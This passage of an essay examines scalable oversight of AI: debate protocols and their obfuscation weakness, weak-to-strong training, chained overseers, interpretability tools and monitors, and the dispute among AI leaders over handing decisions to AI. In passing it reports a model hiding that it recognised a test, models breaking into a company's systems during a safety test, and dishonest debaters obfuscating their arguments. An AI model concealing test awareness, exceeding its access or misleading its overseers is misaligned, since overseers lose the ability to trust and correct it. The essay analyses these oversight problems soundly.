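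The theory behind debate comes from interactive proofs, in which a weak checker questions a powerful prover it does not trust. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) traces the version with two competing provers to a paper that Uriel Feige and Joe Kilian published in 1997. A board game shows why a rival helps. Suppose each player always has ten legal moves, a game lasts twenty moves a side, and the question is whether White can force a win. A direct proof must include White's reply to everything Black might do, which means following 10²⁰ different games. In a debate, the system that says yes plays White, the other plays Black, and the judge reads one game of forty moves. If White can force a win and its player makes no mistakes, White wins, which is the correct result.

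A judge working alone can settle questions in NP, the class of questions whose correct answers have proofs that are quick to check. Irving and colleagues showed that a debate between perfect players can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of questions that a computer can answer with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. Most computer scientists believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP.

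The judge may not have to read much either. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves that the number of places the judge must check in the transcript grows only logarithmically with the problem's length. The judge would check about twice as many places for a problem of a million characters as for one of a thousand. The proof assumes that the judge reads each place correctly, which a tired person might not do.

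In a small early experiment in 2018, the judge was a program that tried to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels. It was right 59.4 per cent of the time on its own, and 88.9 per cent when two competing systems chose the pixels. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues reported results with human judges, who answered questions about stories they had not read. The judges were right 88 per cent of the time after a debate between two models that had read the stories, compared with 60 per cent without any help. But the models' advantage was access to the stories, which the judges could have gained by reading them. The same year, Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested weaker models as judges and got mixed results when the judge could see everything but was worse at reasoning. That case matters most here, because an overseer cannot make up for weaker reasoning by reading the same material.

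Debate also has a theoretical weakness, which Beth Barnes described in 2020 using prime numbers. Suppose a dishonest system claims that 8,051 is prime. It splits the claim into parts, saying that no number from 2 to 30 divides it, none from 31 to 60, and none from 61 to 89. The honest system has to point to the false part, which is easy for 8,051. For a number with several hundred digits, quick tests can show that it is not prime without revealing its factors, so the honest system can establish that one part is false but has no way to find out which. The dishonest system doesn't know either. The honest system could show the judge the quick test, but no such test exists for a long argument about pensions.

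*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) sets out different rules to deal with this. One system, the prover, breaks its claim into parts. The other, the estimator, gives the probability that each part is true instead of having to find the false one. The prover then picks a part where it thinks the estimate is wrong, and the debate continues about that part. Suppose a claim has a thousand parts, one of them is false, and neither system can tell which. The estimator can give every part a probability of 99.9 per cent, and the prover cannot find the one where this estimate is badly wrong. If the parts are independent, the chance that all thousand are true is only about 37 per cent, so the judge has no reason to accept the whole claim.

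However, an honest argument with a thousand slightly doubtful steps does no better under these rules. The guarantee covers only arguments whose conclusion still holds when the probabilities change slightly. It is also a theorem, so it doesn't show how well people would judge such a debate.

### Weak teachers and strong students

Nobody can yet test how well people train a system that surpasses them in everything, so *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), by a team at OpenAI led by Collin Burns, tests a small model in place of the people. The researchers trained the small model, the teacher, on correct answers and had it label new examples. They then trained a much larger model, the student, on those labels, mistakes included. They also trained a copy of the large model on correct answers to see how well it could do, and measured how much of the gap between the teacher and this copy the student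 had closed. If the teacher gets 70 per cent right, the student 84 and the copy 90, the student has closed 14 of the 20 points, or 70 per cent of the gap.

When GPT-4 learned from a teacher about as good as GPT-2, a model from 2019, it closed nearly 80 per cent of the gap on language tasks, but only after the researchers changed the training so that it could keep its own confident answers when the teacher disagreed. On a different task, predicting which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, it closed only about 10 per cent. These figures are three years old and newer models might do better, but the second task most resembles what human raters do.

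A student can outperform its teacher because a large model has already learned a great deal from its training text. It may already be able to recognise a favourable review, so the teacher's labels only have to show it that this is the task. The student mostly doesn't learn the teacher's random mistakes, because they form no pattern, but it can learn systematic ones. According to the theory in *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), the student's performance is limited mainly by the quality of the teacher and by the training objective. The teacher also has to be well calibrated, which means that it is right about 80 per cent of the time when it is 80 per cent confident. Too much training makes the student worse, because it starts to copy the teacher's errors.

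People's mistakes are often systematic. If most raters share a wrong belief about pensions, a model trained on their labels will learn it. The researchers at OpenAI also had correct answers to measure the student against, which people overseeing a system more capable than themselves would not have.

### Chains of overseers

In another proposal, each overseer checks a system only slightly stronger than itself. People check one model, and once they trust it, it helps them check the next. Engels, Baek and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), and they use Elo ratings, the rating system used in chess, to measure how well it works. A player rated 400 points below an opponent can expect to score about one point in eleven games.

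Engels and colleagues gave each model one rating for general ability and others for how well it oversees, or gets past an overseer, in a particular game. A model needs a minimum of general ability to do the job at all, and above a higher level extra ability stops helping. They estimated that a chain of overseers would succeed across a gap of 400 points in general ability 51.7 per cent of the time in debate, 13.5 per cent in Mafia (a party game in which some players hide their roles), 10 per cent in finding flaws planted in computer code, and 9.4 per cent in a war game. The rates fell further when the systems being overseen were stronger.

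Every link in such a chain has to hold. Suppose overseeing is the easier job, so that an overseer beats a system of equal ability ten times out of eleven. The usual Elo formula then gives these results for a gap of 400 points:

| Steps in the chain | Chance that each step holds | Chance that all of them hold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 76% | 58% |
| 3 | 82% | 56% |
| 4 | 85% | 52% |

Smaller steps make each check safer, but they also add places where the chain can break. The best chain in this example has two steps and still fails about four times in ten. A failure may also go unnoticed, and an untrustworthy model would then oversee the next one, much as a bad generation of Plato's guardians could pick its successors.

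### What no jury could do to a general

In some ways the overseers of AI have an easier job than Athenian jurors did. Nobody could find out whether Nicias would have retreated from Syracuse if he had not feared a trial. Developers can ask the same model a question a thousand times and change one detail, such as who will read the answer. If its advice about a siege depends on what the reader hopes to hear, the model is pandering, and overseers can detect this without knowing anything about sieges. But rerunning a decision shows only what else the model might have advised, not what would have happened if somebody had followed that advice.

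Developers can also stage situations, for example by giving a model a chance to cheat and watching whether it does. Plato wanted to test future guardians in a similar way. Such a test is less informative if the subject recognises it. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) report in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that when Anthropic audited its model Claude Opus 4.6 before release, researchers found cases in which the model took the situation to be a test and did not say so.

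Testing also takes time and can do damage. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported in July that some testers were getting far less time with new models before release. The week before, OpenAI's models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a safety test.

Athens could fine, exile or execute a general, but it could not change his character. Developers can retrain a model, though it is hard to be sure what the retraining has done. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that most of the methods it examined for making a model forget dangerous knowledge about hacking appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

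The most unusual power overseers have is to look inside the system. A model works by passing long lists of numbers from one stage to the next, and its developers can record all of them. Interpretability research tries to work out what the numbers mean. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained one copy of a model to describe such a list in words and another copy to rebuild the list from the description alone. Training rewarded the pair for a close match, so the description had to carry information about the original. It did not reward descriptions for being faithful, however, so the researchers confirmed their findings by other methods. In one exercise, AI agents had to work out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model, and those with this tool did better than those without it.

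Simpler tools help too. Shone and Dunlap searched for individual neurons, the small units of a model, that respond to harmful text. These neurons detected such text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than a classifier trained on labelled examples. However, people can only label the examples if they already know what the harm looks like.

Two leading interpretability teams have lowered their ambitions. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced in December 2025 that Google DeepMind's team had turned from reverse-engineering whole models to solving practical problems. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described a similar change at Anthropic a year later, towards work that could help with safety immediately or within 18 months. Tools that turn a model's internal activity into text now support monitors that Anthropic uses on its own models, but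 Lindsey's team does not think the tools are reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

Frontier models are getting harder to monitor, in some respects faster than the UK government's AI Security Institute expected, according to its report *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026). Better monitoring tools would therefore be welcome. In *Suspicious Minds*, Winter (2026) argues from a legal standpoint that developers must not make systems more capable by giving up the ability to scrutinise them.

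### Who has something to lose

Most of the checks on human rulers worked because the rulers had something to lose. Brazilian mayors wanted another term, and Venetian doges knew that inquisitors could embarrass their families after a doge's death. A model has no career or family and never stands for election. Nobody knows whether it could feel shame, and an overseer would be unwise to rely on shame. Developers can switch a model off to stop it from doing more harm, but it is much less clear that the prospect of being switched off makes a model behave better beforehand, as the prospect of losing office does for a mayor. Asking many copies of a model to vote doesn't solve the problem either, because the copies, unlike Condorcet's independent jurors, will mostly make the same mistakes.

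Shame, careers and elections can still influence the people who build and regulate the models, but someone has to check those people. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, reviewed part of a risk report that Anthropic wrote in August 2026. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they worked only from the report and that Anthropic had the right to redact their review or stop its publication. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Even so, a review that the company can veto is a weaker check than the audits in Plato's *Laws*, where the auditors posted their verdicts in the marketplace without asking the officials' permission. METR expects its future reviews to have different terms.

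### Whether to hand decisions over

In November 2026 the leaders of the AI companies argued in public about whether people should keep making the important decisions. Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems once this is safe. They argue that if an AI system can demonstrably cure diseases or prevent disasters better than any person, refusing to let it decide will lead to deaths. They give the example of self-driving cars, saying that people should drive much less if statistics show the cars are safer than human drivers.

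Mills also collected past remarks by Dario Amodei, who was one of the three people who proposed debate in 2018 and is now Anthropic's chief executive. In February Amodei said that society would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI, but on other occasions he said that people should stay in charge of many decisions even if they made worse ones. Critics told Mills that handing over decisions would be a slippery slope towards giving up free will. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that nobody should accept a "handover" of society, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that he wanted people to have agency over the future.

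Amodei called it absurd to suggest that he wanted to surrender human free will, but Axios stood by its report. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that he compared the question to old arguments for autocracy, and said that even if a central authority made faster decisions, this would not justify giving up self-determination. He wanted AI to remain subject to democratic processes, and distinguished AI governing people from AI finishing a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) quotes him accusing rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI business, agreed with Amodei, according to *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*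 (Constantin, 2026).

Self-driving cars are a good argument for delegating some decisions. Crashes happen quickly and are easy to count, so passengers can judge a car by its record without knowing how it steers. But the argument lends little support to delegating decisions whose results nobody can count. Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* describes, as one possibility, an economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think is worth rewarding in people, and there would be no equivalent of crash figures to show whether they were doing it well.

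Amodei's distinction between governing and finishing a task is sensible, though many tasks are also part of government. A welfare office that lets an AI system decide claims from start to finish has automated a task, but it has also made claimants subject to the system's decisions. Claimants would need a way to appeal to a person who could overrule the system. Otherwise a country could hand over much of its government one office at a time without voting to do so.

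Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, spoke at Harvard in October about a "silent consensus" in the industry that machines will take over the running of society. He said that people share this view because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they think it is good, and he urged his audience to reject it (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). He published the lecture as *The Silent Consensus* (2026). The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, worries more that people will stop understanding finance, politics and science. If he is right, people could keep every formal power over AI systems but no longer know when to use it.

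Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman went further on 30 November. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) explains that they want the AI companies to agree on these limits and to have safeguards in place before each increase in capability. This would limit the knowledge gap, which nobody could do with a general or a minister, and the results of Engels and his colleagues suggest that oversight is easier when the gap is smaller. But a company that stopped at the limit would lose ground to any rival that did not, so each would want proof that the others had stopped too. That proof would have to come from testers who already get too little time with new models.
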